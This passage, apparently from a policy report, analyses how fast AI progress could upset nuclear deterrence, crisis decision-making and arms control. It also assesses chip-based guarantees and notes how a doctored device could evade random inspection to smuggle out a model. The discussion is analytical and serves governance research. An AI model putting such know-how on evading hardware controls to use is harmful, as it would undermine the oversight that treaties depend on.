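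The qualification "in every case" matters because problems that are intractable at their worst are often easy in practice, and an attacker needs the right answer only for the situation it faces. But the defender helps to choose that situation and can use decoys to make it a hard one. Lack of information is harder to overcome than lack of computing power, since no computer can locate a submarine whose traces never reached a sensor. Geist's argument gives a would-be attacker good reason to distrust its assessment of the situation, but it does not prove that the assessment would be wrong.

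### What the other side expects from AI

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that a lead of a couple of years in superintelligence would probably let one side destroy a rival's nuclear forces before the rival could use them. He expects better sensors to find mobile launchers and even the quietest current submarines, and he thinks robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Much of this argument depends on limiting the claim to current submarines, which leaves out whatever the rival does in response.

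*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can overpower others but still fears their nuclear weapons, from a "strategic monopoly", in which it no longer fears them. A cyberweapon able to wreck a country's infrastructure might bring subnuclear dominance. A strategic monopoly would take something like a "transparent ocean" that exposed submarines, or a defence that stopped every missile. The paper presents these as possibilities and does not estimate their likelihood. It also lists AI-generated deception as a possible superweapon, but a weaker state could use the same deception to hide its launchers.

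Missile defence has disappointed its supporters for decades. Lalwani says a defence against long-range missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track perhaps hundreds of missiles moving at 20 times the speed of sound, and hit them. Attackers can add decoys, which usually cost less than the interceptors needed to counter them. According to Winter-Levy, the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and could perhaps stop North Korea's missiles, but not an arsenal the size of Russia's.

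Aschenbrenner points to Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024, when Israel and its allies stopped about 99% of 300 missiles. Many were in fact slow drones, and none carried a nuclear warhead. If 300 nuclear warheads met a defence that good, three would still get through. Stopping most of the incoming weapons can be enough when they carry ordinary explosives, but it is far from enough when they are nuclear.

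*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes a better argument, based mainly on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can add missiles for far less than the defender must spend to stop them. Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, even without progress in robotics, because so much of the cost is engineering and paperwork. A country with an AI lead could then afford surveillance and defences on a scale that nobody has attempted, while its rival still paid the old price for each new missile.

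Pimpale's figures are less favourable to the defender than they look, because the example assumes a hundredfold cut in the price of an interceptor, to $100,000. A tenfold cut would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile, and the missile's owner could still add decoys. The rival's costs would also fall. If costs fell tenfold at a steady rate over nine years, a rival seven months behind would pay about 16% more than the leader, and one three years behind would pay a little over twice as much. The argument is strongest against a country that cannot use AI in its own arms industry at all, and China is not such a country.

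### Checking the submarine example

Pruet and colleagues open their paper by imagining a speed-up in undersea sensing, a scenario that depends on the schedule for the US Navy's Columbia-class submarines. The Navy wants to buy the last of the twelve in the 2035 fiscal year, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy Columbia (SSBN-826) Class Ballistic Missile Submarine Program* (2025). It bought the second in 2024 and expects delivery in April 2030, the defence website 19FortyFive reports. If the last boat also takes about six years to build and another year to prepare, it would begin its first patrol in about 2042. Its planned service life of 42 years would then end in about 2084.

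If undersea sensing advances ten times faster from 2030, by 2040 it will reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. That is 46 years beyond the last boat's retirement, so the figure of fifty years that Pruet and colleagues give is about right. Sensing would reach the level expected for 2084 much sooner, in the middle of 2035, at about the time the Navy ordered the boat. Smaller accelerations would also upset the plan:

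| Speed-up from 2030 | When sensing reaches the level expected for 2084 |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 2057 |
| 3 times | 2048 |
| 5 times | 2041 |
| 10 times | 2035 |

The arithmetic is sound, but it gives only the amount of progress, not what the discoveries would be. If the science of 2084 could not find a well-designed submarine, reaching that level of science early would not weaken submarine-based deterrence.

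Recent studies mostly suggest that missile submarines will remain hard to detect. In 2018 the Pentagon called them "virtually undetectable" on patrol, though it promised to guard against advances in detection. Sanchez (2026) examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*. Only AI that helps pick a submarine's noise out of underwater recordings improved detection, and the gain was gradual. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

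In *Undersea nuclear forces*, Stefanick (2025) also expects missile submarines to remain reliable for 20 years and beyond. Submarines are now so quiet that they occasionally collide because neither crew has heard the other. Stefanick argues that better sensors should protect missile submarines more than threaten them, because a navy can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than across a distant ocean. This advantage matters most to Russia and China, which keep their noisier boats close to home behind ships, aircraft and mines, while American boats rely on the size of the open ocean.

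An older study, *Transparent Oceans?* (Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues, 2020), concluded the opposite. It judged that the oceans would probably become transparent by the 2050s and warned that avoiding detection might prove impossible. Sanchez's study is newer and looks at the technologies one by one, which is a reason to give it more weight. But experts have disagreed about this within the past six years, so we can't be certain that the oceans will stay opaque.

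None of these dates applies directly if research accelerates. Stefanick's 20 years of safety run to 2045, but with a tenfold speed-up from 2030, sensing would reach its 2045 level in the middle of 2031. The developments that the Australian study places in the 2050s would arrive in 2032. The part of Stefanick's case that rests on the usual pace of engineering would no longer hold, but the physical part would, because more research does not make seawater carry a faint sound any farther.

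Progress might also come in one jump. Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, calculate that at the pace of 1994 to 2016, scientists would not have predicted protein structures as accurately as AlphaFold does until the 2070s. Few analysts in 2015 would have forecast such a jump. But AlphaFold's developers had a large public collection of known structures to learn from, while a navy hunting submarines has few confirmed examples and an opponent working hard to supply false ones.

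### Whether countermeasures would arrive in time

Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken deterrence if the defender changed nothing, and his critics would presumably accept that a defender with enough time could restore it. The main question is therefore whether defenders would deploy countermeasures before attackers deployed the new capabilities.

Suppose a navy needs six years to turn a discovery into a system that can find its rival's submarines. The rival needs a year to notice and four more to respond.

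| Who builds faster | Threat ready after | Response ready after | Time exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 6 years | 5 years | None |
| Both, three times faster | 2 years | 2 years 4 months | 4 months |
| Only the attacker, three times faster | 2 years | 5 years | 3 years |

Even if both sides accelerate equally, a short gap opens in this case because the rival still takes a year to notice. AI might shorten that delay too, but a discovery made inside a data centre would leave fewer outward signs than a new shipyard. Good intelligence about a rival's research could be more useful than a faster response.

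The gap also depends on what kind of response the defender needs. Generous and colleagues, one of whom is also the lead author of the OpenAI paper, point out that even modest changes to American warheads typically take a decade. They expect AI to make weapons programmes and science move at different speeds, when defence planners have relied on the two keeping pace with each other. No country could replace its submarines within a three-year gap.

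A frightened government could still take many simpler measures, such as the netting over roads and dummy missile launchers that Lalwani mentions. These need no advanced AI and could be in place within months. They would not restore full confidence, but they might leave an attacker unsure of success, which is usually enough to deter. Submarines may be harder to protect in this way. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that engineers will always be able to improve underwater drones faster than the crewed submarines that have to avoid them.

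The Cold War offers a partial precedent. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was at times very good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but it also had missiles on land, and the United States never came close to being able to disarm it. A gap in one kind of protection is dangerous only if the others fail during the same period.

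Some countries protect their nuclear weapons in fewer ways than others. Britain relies entirely on four submarines to deliver its nuclear weapons, so a breakthrough that would only worry the United States could leave Britain without a deterrent. North Korea, which Fearon uses as an example, has a small arsenal that better surveillance and missile defence would threaten long before they threatened Russia's.

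Winter-Levy and Lalwani concede that a very fast AI takeoff could change their conclusion. Countermeasures are a good response to a rival that gains two or three years of progress at a time, but a much weaker one if the rival gains several decades before anyone outside its laboratories understands what has happened. The rival would still have to build the weapons, however.

### A strike that works, a strike that rivals fear and an arms race

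A successful disarming strike is the least likely way for AI to upset deterrence between large nuclear powers. It would require a breakthrough in detection, a large force built in time to use it, a rival that failed to respond, and a leader willing to risk many cities on an untested plan. But a state that succeeded could dictate terms to the others, so even a small chance deserves attention.

Fear of such a strike is much more likely, because it requires only that a government believe one is possible. Fearon doubts that leaders would plan a first strike in cold blood, and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side thinks the other may be about to attack. Brundage, in the same collection, warns that a state which expects to lose its deterrent could feel it had to strike first. The American government might know that it could not find all of China's launchers, but it would have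 trouble proving this to China without revealing what it could find.

Frightened governments would also try to make retaliation more certain. Goldstein and Salib suggest that the United States might let more people order a launch, in case an attacker killed the president, and that more countries might build systems like Perimeter. Pimpale expects heavier reliance on launching missiles as soon as sensors report an attack. Each of these steps would make a first strike less likely to succeed, but would also raise the risk of an accidental war, started for example by a faulty radar.

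The most probable result is an expensive arms race to restore the ability to retaliate. Generous and colleagues doubt that the United States could modify its existing forces fast enough, so they favour preparing many ways to strike back, including weapons it once designed but chose not to deploy. They admit that this could start a destabilising race. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, think better surveillance could also start such a race, but they note new technology could improve warning, communications and deception too, all of which help a state's weapons survive.

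Even a small missile defence can start such a race. The United States left the treaty limiting missile defences in 2002 and then built a few dozen long-range interceptors, which could not have stopped a Russian attack. Russia still developed new weapons to get round them, including Poseidon, because it had to consider what American defences might become. AI would give every nuclear power similar worries about several technologies at once.

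An arms race of this kind would be costly and risky, but much better than conquest. It would also give the declining state in the theory of preventive war an alternative to attacking, if that state can afford to keep up.

### What nuclear weapons do not protect

Only nine states have nuclear weapons. The rest rely on their own armed forces, on allies or on the restraint of their neighbours, and AI could make these states much easier to defeat. Fearon gives the example of Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it to conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. His argument implies that if rapid progress made such victories more common, non-nuclear states would have a strong reason to build nuclear weapons.

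He does see some protection for them. He thinks better surveillance and targeting should favour the defender, since attackers have to cross open ground. Armies that suspect hackers have penetrated their systems may also be less willing to start complicated operations. These are guesses, as he says, and a large enough lead on one side could outweigh both.

Nuclear powers also have interests that are not worth a nuclear war. Goldstein and Salib point out that America's arsenal did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because nobody would have believed a threat to destroy Moscow over it. They expect a state with a monopoly on AGI to win wars of this kind almost at will. If that state were China, the United States could still defend its own territory but would lose much of its power to protect anyone else's. The leading state could also take disputed territory in pieces, each too small for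 its rival to run a serious risk over.

Economic dominance is even harder to deter. A country that outgrew the rest of the world could buy allies and cut its rivals off from trade without ever provoking them enough to make a nuclear threat believable. Those rivals would remain independent but lose most of their influence.

Nuclear weapons also do little to deter the small groups with biological or chemical weapons that worry Fearon most. Deterrence works by threatening someone who can be identified and who has something to lose. Generous and colleagues list being unable to identify the attacker among the main ways deterrence could fail. A government that suffered an engineered epidemic might not know for months whether a state, a terrorist group or a careless laboratory had caused it, and its nuclear-armed submarines would be no use against a terrorist group or a laboratory.

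## Decisions, treaties and institutions that do not speed up

Governments have learned to live with dangerous weapons before, mostly by talking, passing laws and agreeing on limits. These all take time, and AI may not speed them up nearly as much as it speeds up research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates this mismatch with a thought experiment in which people are awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

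### How long a crisis lasts

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a Cuban missile crisis that lasts 31 hours. President Kennedy gets 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum, and Vasily Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his submarine's captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo. In reality, Kennedy and his advisers deliberated in secret for six days before he announced the blockade, and on the first day most of them leaned towards bombing. His brother Robert later wrote that a decision made within 24 hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks".

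Faster research would not by itself shorten a crisis. The pace of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962 depended on how soon the missiles would be ready, how fast ships sailed and how long messages took to arrive. One of Khrushchev's letters took nearly twelve hours to reach the White House. A new weapon can shorten such deadlines, as ballistic missiles did when they cut the warning of a nuclear attack from hours to about half an hour. But a tenfold rise in the rate of invention does not cut every deadline to a tenth, so 31 hours is a poor forecast of how long such a crisis would last.

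The prediction that crises would become more frequent is easier to defend. If new weapons cause crises, a decade that produces a century's worth of new weapons should have about as many crises as a century. Governments would also have less time to learn from each crisis. Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline eight months after the Cuban missile crisis. If technology had been advancing ten times as fast, those eight months would have brought nearly seven years' worth of change.

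A crisis could become extremely short if armed forces let machines decide when to fire. Miles Brundage, in Kreps and colleagues, calls this a flash war, after the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated traders made American share prices plunge and then mostly recover within about half an hour. An automatic five-second pause in trading helped to stop that fall, and the exchanges later cancelled the most abnormal trades, but a missile strike cannot be undone. Brundage thinks hotlines may be too slow to stop a flash war. Karl Mueller replies, in effect, that wars have hardly ever started by accident. That record is good evidence about forces that wait for a human order, but much weaker evidence about forces that let machines decide when to fire.

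### Treaties at the old pace

Faster research does not change the timetables of elections, budgets, laws and treaties. If technology moved ten times faster, an American president's four-year term would cover 40 years of progress at the ordinary pace, as though the winner of the 1948 election had governed until 1988.

Past arms control talks between Washington and Moscow took years. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969 and produced an agreement in May 1972, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks. The second round began that November and led to a treaty that was signed in June 1979 but never came into force, according to NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II)*. President Reagan proposed the next treaty, START I, in the early 1980s, and the two sides signed it in July 1991. The collapse of the Soviet Union then delayed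 its entry into force for several more years, according to the Arms Control Association.

| Agreement | First talks to signature | Ordinary progress in that time, at three times the speed | At ten times the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I | 2 years 6 months | 8 years | 25 years |
| SALT II | 6 years 7 months | 20 years | 66 years |
| START I | 9 years 1 month | 27 years | 91 years |
| New START (2010) | 11 months | 3 years | 9 years |

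New START was quick partly because it replaced an existing treaty. Even so, Collina notes, both countries had seven years from its entry into force to meet its limits.

These times could be shorter. Politics caused much of the delay, including more than a year when the Soviet delegation refused to attend the START talks. In July 1963, after years of failure, American, British and Soviet negotiators took under two weeks to agree on a ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and it came into force that October. The Cuban missile crisis had frightened their leaders into wanting a ban. Governments can therefore move at something like the speed the argument requires, but a plan that relies on a scare to prompt them runs the risk that the scare becomes a disaster before they act.

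The talks on autonomous weapons are a current example of slow diplomacy. Countries have discussed these weapons under a United Nations convention since 2014. At the review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document, Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open. The 128 countries will keep talking until 2028, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*.

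*Killer robots* (Foulkes, 2026) reports that humanitarian groups warn that military AI is advancing far faster than diplomacy. The speed of drone development in Ukraine supports this warning, but slower technology would probably not have changed Russia's position. Any one country can block an agreement in a forum that requires consensus. Supporters of a treaty can leave the forum, as the campaigners against landmines did in 1996. They had a treaty ready to sign about fourteen months later, but the United States, Russia and China have never joined it.

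### Limits on last year's weapons

A treaty signed in time can also limit the wrong thing. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers for five years but left out bombers and allowed upgrades, according to UC San Diego's *Brief History of Arms Control Agreements*. The United States had already begun deploying a missile with three separately aimed warheads in 1970. A country that fitted this missile to a thousand single-warhead launchers would go from one thousand warheads to three thousand without breaking the freeze.

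Ford and Brezhnev agreed at Vladivostok in 1974 to limit each side to 1,320 multiple-warhead systems, according to the Nuclear Museum. The resulting treaty, SALT II, wasn't signed for almost five more years, partly because the two sides disagreed about how to count newly developed long-range cruise missiles. Both governments largely kept to its limits for several years, although they were not bound by them. The first binding limits on warheads came into force with START I in December 1994, 24 years after the first multiple-warhead missile entered service.

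Suppose that ten kinds of weapon matter, and that each new kind makes the oldest one obsolete. Two governments start negotiating a treaty that lists all ten, and take seven years to agree. If a new kind appears once a decade, the treaty covers all ten of the kinds that matter when it is signed and nine of them ten years later. If a new kind appears every three years, it covers eight at signature and five ten years later. If a new kind appears every year, it covers three at signature and none three years later, when both governments could comply fully without giving up anything useful.

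Small drones have already made the 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe partly outdated. It set ceilings for categories such as tanks, artillery and combat aircraft, according to UC San Diego, and a quadcopter carrying a grenade fits none of them.

Diplomats can keep a treaty from falling behind new technology by banning a purpose instead of specific items. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 covers any toxic chemical meant for use as a weapon, including those nobody has invented yet. After the Novichok poisoning in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, member states took about 20 months to agree to add that family of nerve agents to the convention's lists, but the convention already banned their use as weapons.

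A ban on using a technology for certain purposes is harder to verify than a limit on launchers, which inspectors can count. The 1972 convention on biological weapons bans by purpose and has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union "blatantly violated" it, as Brundage puts it. AI makes verification harder because one model can design both medicines and poisons. Negotiators would often have to choose between a ban they can verify but that soon goes out of date and one that lasts but is easy to violate.

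### Too early to know, too late to change

Scholars of regulation use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the rules that govern it. Some of the causes have little to do with AI. Companies know more about their products than officials do, can pay experts more, and lobby to keep rules that suit them.

David Collingridge described a related difficulty, now called the Collingridge dilemma, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology's course while it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, factories, jobs and armies depend on it, and its course is harder to change.

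In 1969, for example, a ban on flight tests might have stopped missiles with multiple warheads, and each side could have watched for cheating. Once the tests had succeeded, satellites could count the missiles but not the warheads inside them. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been national security adviser in 1969, said he wished he had thought harder about what a world with such missiles would be like.

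When technology spreads faster, governments have less time to act between learning its effects and the point when it is too entrenched to change. Suppose that period is eight years and a government needs three years to write and pass a rule. The government has five years to spare. If the technology spreads ten times faster and the rule still takes three years, the period shrinks to about ten months and the rule arrives more than two years late.

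That calculation assumes that adoption speeds up as much as discovery does. This might be true of software, but anything that needs new factories and retrained soldiers would spread more slowly, for the same reasons that armies are slow to absorb inventions. The delay would also give regulators more time.

The response to quantum computers relied on a long warning. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor published a method by which a large enough quantum computer could break widely used codes. According to Pruet and colleagues, the American standards institute announced a competition to find replacements in 2015 and published the first finished standards in 2024. They add that organisations would have needed many years to switch even if the new codes had been ready at once. Governments could safely wait 21 years before starting because quantum computers improved slowly. At ten times the pace,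 the same progress would have taken about two years.

Pruet and colleagues worry that the present calm is a "false stability". Experts cannot agree on whether AI will upset existing defences, so expensive preparations look premature and governments put them off. They also argue that it hardly matters whether far more capable AI is two years away or ten, because both are very short compared with the time security institutions take to change. This slightly overstates the case, since ten years is enough time for another arms control treaty like New START, while two might be enough only to set up a hotline.

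### Not knowing who is ahead

Governments would have to make these decisions knowing little about what their rivals can do. AI is harder to assess than missiles partly because, as Kreps points out, progress lies mostly in data, private code and computer clusters. Pruet and colleagues add that a small data centre might produce an important military discovery while giving outsiders almost nothing to observe. New weapons have usually required test ranges, large budgets and hundreds of scientists, which intelligence agencies have relied on noticing.

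The same AI might uncover a rival's secrets by piecing them together from public information. Pruet and colleagues think it could approximate what ministers said in a closed meeting without anyone spying on the meeting. A government might therefore know more about its rival's intentions but less about the rival's weapons.

Governments can estimate roughly how much computing power a rival has because, as Brundage notes, few companies make the most advanced chips and large clusters need conspicuous amounts of electricity. They cannot tell as easily what that computing power is used for or who controls it, since one country can run a data centre in another. Better algorithms also get more out of the same chips, so an estimate of chips reflects a country's capacity to develop AI more than the AI it already has.

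Governments have misjudged weapons that were easier to observe than AI systems. In the late 1950s American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviet Union could soon have hundreds of long-range missiles, and John F. Kennedy campaigned for president on the "missile gap". After seeing satellite photographs in 1961, analysts cut the estimate to between 10 and 25, and the true number was probably four. Uncertainty about a rival's strength is one of the standard explanations for war, and with AI both sides might believe they were ahead, or both might believe they were behind.

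### Whether a slow race or a fast one is safer

Kreps fears the long, uncertain period before AGI more than AGI itself. In her chapter, she points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when uncertainty between the superpowers led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster progress would shorten the period before AGI. She hopes that AGI would help governments predict how others would interpret their actions.

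Brundage thinks speed is the danger. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all said in their safety policies that they might relax their safeguards if competitors did. Companies that had once held back a finished model for months were giving outside testers days or weeks. He adds that the Cold War became somewhat stable only after strategists had spent years working out ideas such as mutual destruction, whereas the balance in AI could shift within weeks.

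Part of the disagreement is about how yearly risk adds up over time. Suppose the murky period lasts 20 years and has a 1% chance of war each year, for a total risk of about 18%. If a race cuts the period to four years, the total risk falls as long as the yearly chance stays below about 5%. At 3% a year the total is 11%, and at 6% it is 22%. Kreps could therefore accept that speed makes each year more dangerous and still be right overall, but only if the danger largely ends when AGI arrives, which Brundage gives good reasons to doubt.

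Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open. She assumes that governments can follow each other's test results and computing power, and she concedes that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. Competition seems to be discouraging this openness. Anthropic and OpenAI, for example, are keeping the details of their cryptographic findings secret. If a faster race is usually more secretive, it would not give governments the clarity her argument requires.

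Clarity about who is ahead does not always calm a rival. In October 1961 the American government announced that it knew it was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev could no longer bluff about Soviet strength, and historians often count this among his reasons for putting missiles in Cuba the next year.

Kreps and Brundage also had different timetables in mind. Kreps expected AGI in 15 to 30 years, while Brundage expected computers to do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. His date may be too early, because AI agents still do very little high-level planning, but AI's results in mathematics in 2026 fit his timetable much better than hers. If the murky period lasted only a few years, a faster race would have less time to cut from it.

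Mueller thinks the actual rate of progress matters less than what leaders believe about it. For example, China's leaders might be content to let the Americans reach AGI first if they expected to make better use of it, or if they doubted that Washington could control a system built by a private company. Mueller accepts that AI may make the world change faster and less predictably, but doubts that this would be a severe problem, because leaders dislike knowingly taking large risks when they go to war. Kreps worries about the risks they take unknowingly.

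Some evidence could help settle the dispute. If speed brings clarity, governments' estimates of rival AI systems should become more accurate as progress accelerates, and analysts could check old estimates against each model a company releases. If Brundage is right, testing times should keep shrinking and companies should disclose less when a competitor gets close. War games could vary the speed of progress separately from the players' knowledge of it, because the two tend to change together in the real world. To test Mueller's view, researchers would need to know whether officials' fears follow measured capability or headlines and company announcements. Interviews could show some of this now, but the best records will stay classified for decades.

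### What AI could do for the people deciding

One objection is that AI would speed up thinking in government too. According to Pruet and colleagues, AI can already forecast world events about as accurately as experts. A minister could have AI summarise a thousand pages of intelligence in a minute and raise objections to every option. In 1962, such help might have given Kennedy in one day some of what his advisers took six days to work out.

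MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest more unusual uses. Two governments could each give their secrets to an AI delegate, and the delegates would negotiate, report only the agreed terms and forget the rest. This could help the governments reach a deal without revealing their strength to each other. A "treaty bot" could enforce an agreement that neither side trusted the other to keep. AI might also watch for violations. Brundage points out that past treaties needed years of basic research on verification, and AI could shorten such research.

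But a government would have to be sure that the other side had not tampered with the AI delegate, and researchers are still bad at inspecting AI systems for hidden loyalties. The two sides would therefore have to negotiate over the delegate before it could negotiate for them. Forecasts have limits too. Fearon argues that even AGI could not predict with certainty whether the United States and China will be at war in a given year, because the outcome depends on too many small events. A reliable estimate of a 6% risk would be useful, but a president could not use it to determine whether a particular blockade would be the mistake that led to war. Kreps herself warns that governments could compound a model's errors if they treated its output as neutral truth.

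AI would speed up only part of the work of negotiating. If analysis and drafting took up two-fifths of a seven-year negotiation and AI did them instantly, the talks would still last more than four years. MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves doubt that superintelligence would make it dramatically faster to create new treaties and institutions.

Officials may not have the best AI tools. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that in March 2025, British and American civil servants doing sensitive work could not easily use the most powerful models available to the public. Governments can fix that with secure computers and new purchasing rules. Getting leaders to take unwelcome advice from AI will be harder, since many already choose their human advisers for loyalty.

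AI is therefore likely to help most in crises, where a few people need good analysis quickly, and with the technical side of verification. It would help less with a treaty that one government does not want.

### Decisions that would wait for people

Some decisions are slow because of legal requirements. The American constitution requires two-thirds of the senators voting to approve a treaty, and elections come on fixed dates. Other decisions are slow because governments have chosen to leave them to people. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Leaders could change that policy more easily than a constitution, and Brundage expects competition to make caution about military automation seem an intolerable disadvantage. A government that finds human decision-making too slow can hand more decisions to machines, but that would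 make a flash war more likely.

Decisions about what a country wants are the hardest to delegate to AI. An AI adviser can estimate the risk of war over Taiwan, but it cannot decide how much risk Americans or Chinese should take. It also cannot make a parliament trust a rival or voters accept a loss of territory or status. People usually need time to change their minds about such things, and they may refuse.

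President Carter sent SALT II to the Senate in June 1979, after nearly seven years of talks. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan that December. In January Carter asked the Senate to delay its vote, and it never voted on the treaty.

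## Proposals for keeping the peace during the transition

Most proposals for avoiding war during such a transition aim to make one of the argument's five premises false. Governments could slow AI research, keep military uses of AI recognisable, share the gains, make their promises easier to believe, or build a new kind of deterrence. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, expects one side to pull ahead and wants that side to be the democracies.

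### Agreed limits on AI development

The most direct proposal is a treaty that limits how far or how fast states develop AI. Rendall and colleagues describe proposals to restrict superintelligence and to impose a worldwide moratorium on the most advanced models. Even a partial slowdown could help. In the worked example of preventive war, a shift in power leads to war if it happens in one year but not if it takes seven.

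Hendrycks and colleagues think a voluntary moratorium would fail. Under the usual plan, countries would stop once their models showed dangerous abilities such as hacking, but those are the abilities that armed forces want. Each government would also suspect the others of carrying on in secret.

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues that countries would have too much to gain by cheating on an AI treaty. The arms control of the 1980s was stable because both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons. A country that secretly builds a hundred more warheads gains almost nothing if each side already has 5,000, but it gains a monopoly if neither side has any. He thinks an AI treaty would resemble disarmament to zero, because a lead of a few months could be decisive.

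How much a country would gain by cheating on an agreed limit depends on how fast AI improves. At today's pace, a country that gained six months by cheating would have a slightly shorter lead than American companies already have over Chinese ones, and that lead has not let the United States dictate to China. If the country could use those six months to start an intelligence explosion, Aschenbrenner would be right that a short lead could be decisive. A limit is therefore safer if governments agree on it well before AI can do most AI research.

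Countries that agreed to limit AI development would also have to verify that the others were complying. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) explains that a rival would need to know both that the declared AI systems follow the rules and that no undeclared ones exist. Ruling out undeclared systems is harder, and might require inspectors to track most of a country's large computer clusters. Rendall and colleagues warn that better algorithms will eventually let developers build superintelligence on widely available hardware. If training became three times more efficient each year, a system that needs a million chips today would need about 4,000 in five years. A treaty that also restricted research on algorithms would slow this down, but it would still be wise to treat any limit based on counting chips as temporary.

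### Controlling the weapons instead of the AI

The political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in Kreps and colleagues, argue that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control. To find out whether a model serves a hospital or an air force, inspectors would have to see its code, training data and how people use it, all of which companies and armies want to keep secret. Nuclear inspectors could visit a power station without learning much about the country's tanks and aircraft, so governments were more willing to let them in.

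Vaynman and Volpe would try to keep military uses of AI recognisable without restricting AI itself. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies whose members would put cryptographic marks in military AI, run it on distinctive hardware and design it so that people could follow its reasoning. Members would supply advanced military AI only to countries that accepted the same rules.

Long-range missiles are a precedent for making weapons easier to distinguish from similar technology. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos while space rockets still stood above ground, which made the two easy to tell apart. Companies might join the cartel to avoid losing customers. American chemical firms, for example, supported the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated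 markets could have cost them $600 million a year.

One objection is that a cheat would leave off the mark. Vaynman and Volpe reply that early commitments make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. A more serious difficulty is that their plan, as they acknowledge, requires secret advantages to be small and short-lived. That is reasonable if AI improves gradually, but not in the compressed century that makes a plan necessary. The cartel would also miss many of the new weapons. For example, a submarine detector designed by AI but containing no AI would carry no mark.

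### Sharing the gains

If rivals gained equally from AI, none would have to fear falling behind. Mueller suggests that American and Chinese firms could exchange technology or develop some AI together. A more ambitious idea is to give one international project a monopoly on advanced AI. The model is the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put atomic energy under an international authority. The Soviet Union rejected that plan, which would have let the United States keep its bombs until the controls were in place. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI monopoly to meet some of the same obstacles.

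Sharing medicines and cheap energy would give a trailing country more to lose from a war, but would leave it just as weak militarily. Sharing AI systems would narrow the military gap, but would also make a hostile rival better at attacking, and AI companies would be giving away what they sell. The leading country is unlikely to share them unless it is already very worried about war.

Safety research is much easier to share, since no government gains if a rival loses control of its AI. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Rendall and colleagues recommend a similar exchange on AI, beginning with Chinese experts joining existing international forums. This would reduce the risk of accidents but do little to keep the United States and China equal.

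### Guarantees built into chips

Governments could also build the rules into the hardware. *Part III* of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes AI chips that each carry a small extra processor. The processor would check what the chip was doing and could enforce rules that governments had agreed, and the device would disable itself if anyone tampered with it. The rules could stop a state from using AI to upset the balance of power or undermine another's nuclear deterrent. The attraction is that the chip would still enforce the agreement even if the next president wanted to break it, which is what the commitment problem requires.

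Each side would suspect the other of building in a secret way round the rules. Aarne and Petrie therefore suggest that every output could pass through two processors, one made by each bloc, and the device could lock if the processors disagreed. They think the extra security might add 10% to costs instead of 5%.

Factories would also need inspectors. If they took apart one finished device in every thousand, chosen at random, they would have a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 doctored ones and an over 99% chance of catching a batch of 5,000. But someone trying to smuggle a powerful model out of the system might need only one doctored device, which inspectors would miss 999 times in 1,000. The scheme would have other safeguards, but this one works much better against secret large-scale training than against theft.

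Patell and Guest report that the technology may take several more years to develop. Millions of chips without it are already in use, and governments would have to register or replace them. Writing a rule that blocks dangerous inventions but not useful ones is also difficult, since an AI system barred from designing weapons could still do general research that leads to them. A cap on the total computing power each country uses for research would avoid this problem, but it would slow medical research as much as weapons research.

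### Promising not to crush a rival

Patell and Guest consider what the United States could do if it seemed likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage. They want it to convince other countries that it would not use that advantage to threaten their survival, so that those countries would have less reason to attack first. They call this strategy restraint.

The promise is hard to believe because a penalty that looks large today may be trivial to a country that AI has made much richer and stronger. Leaders also change, so a rival that trusts the current president may still fear the next one, or fear how overwhelming power would change either of them.

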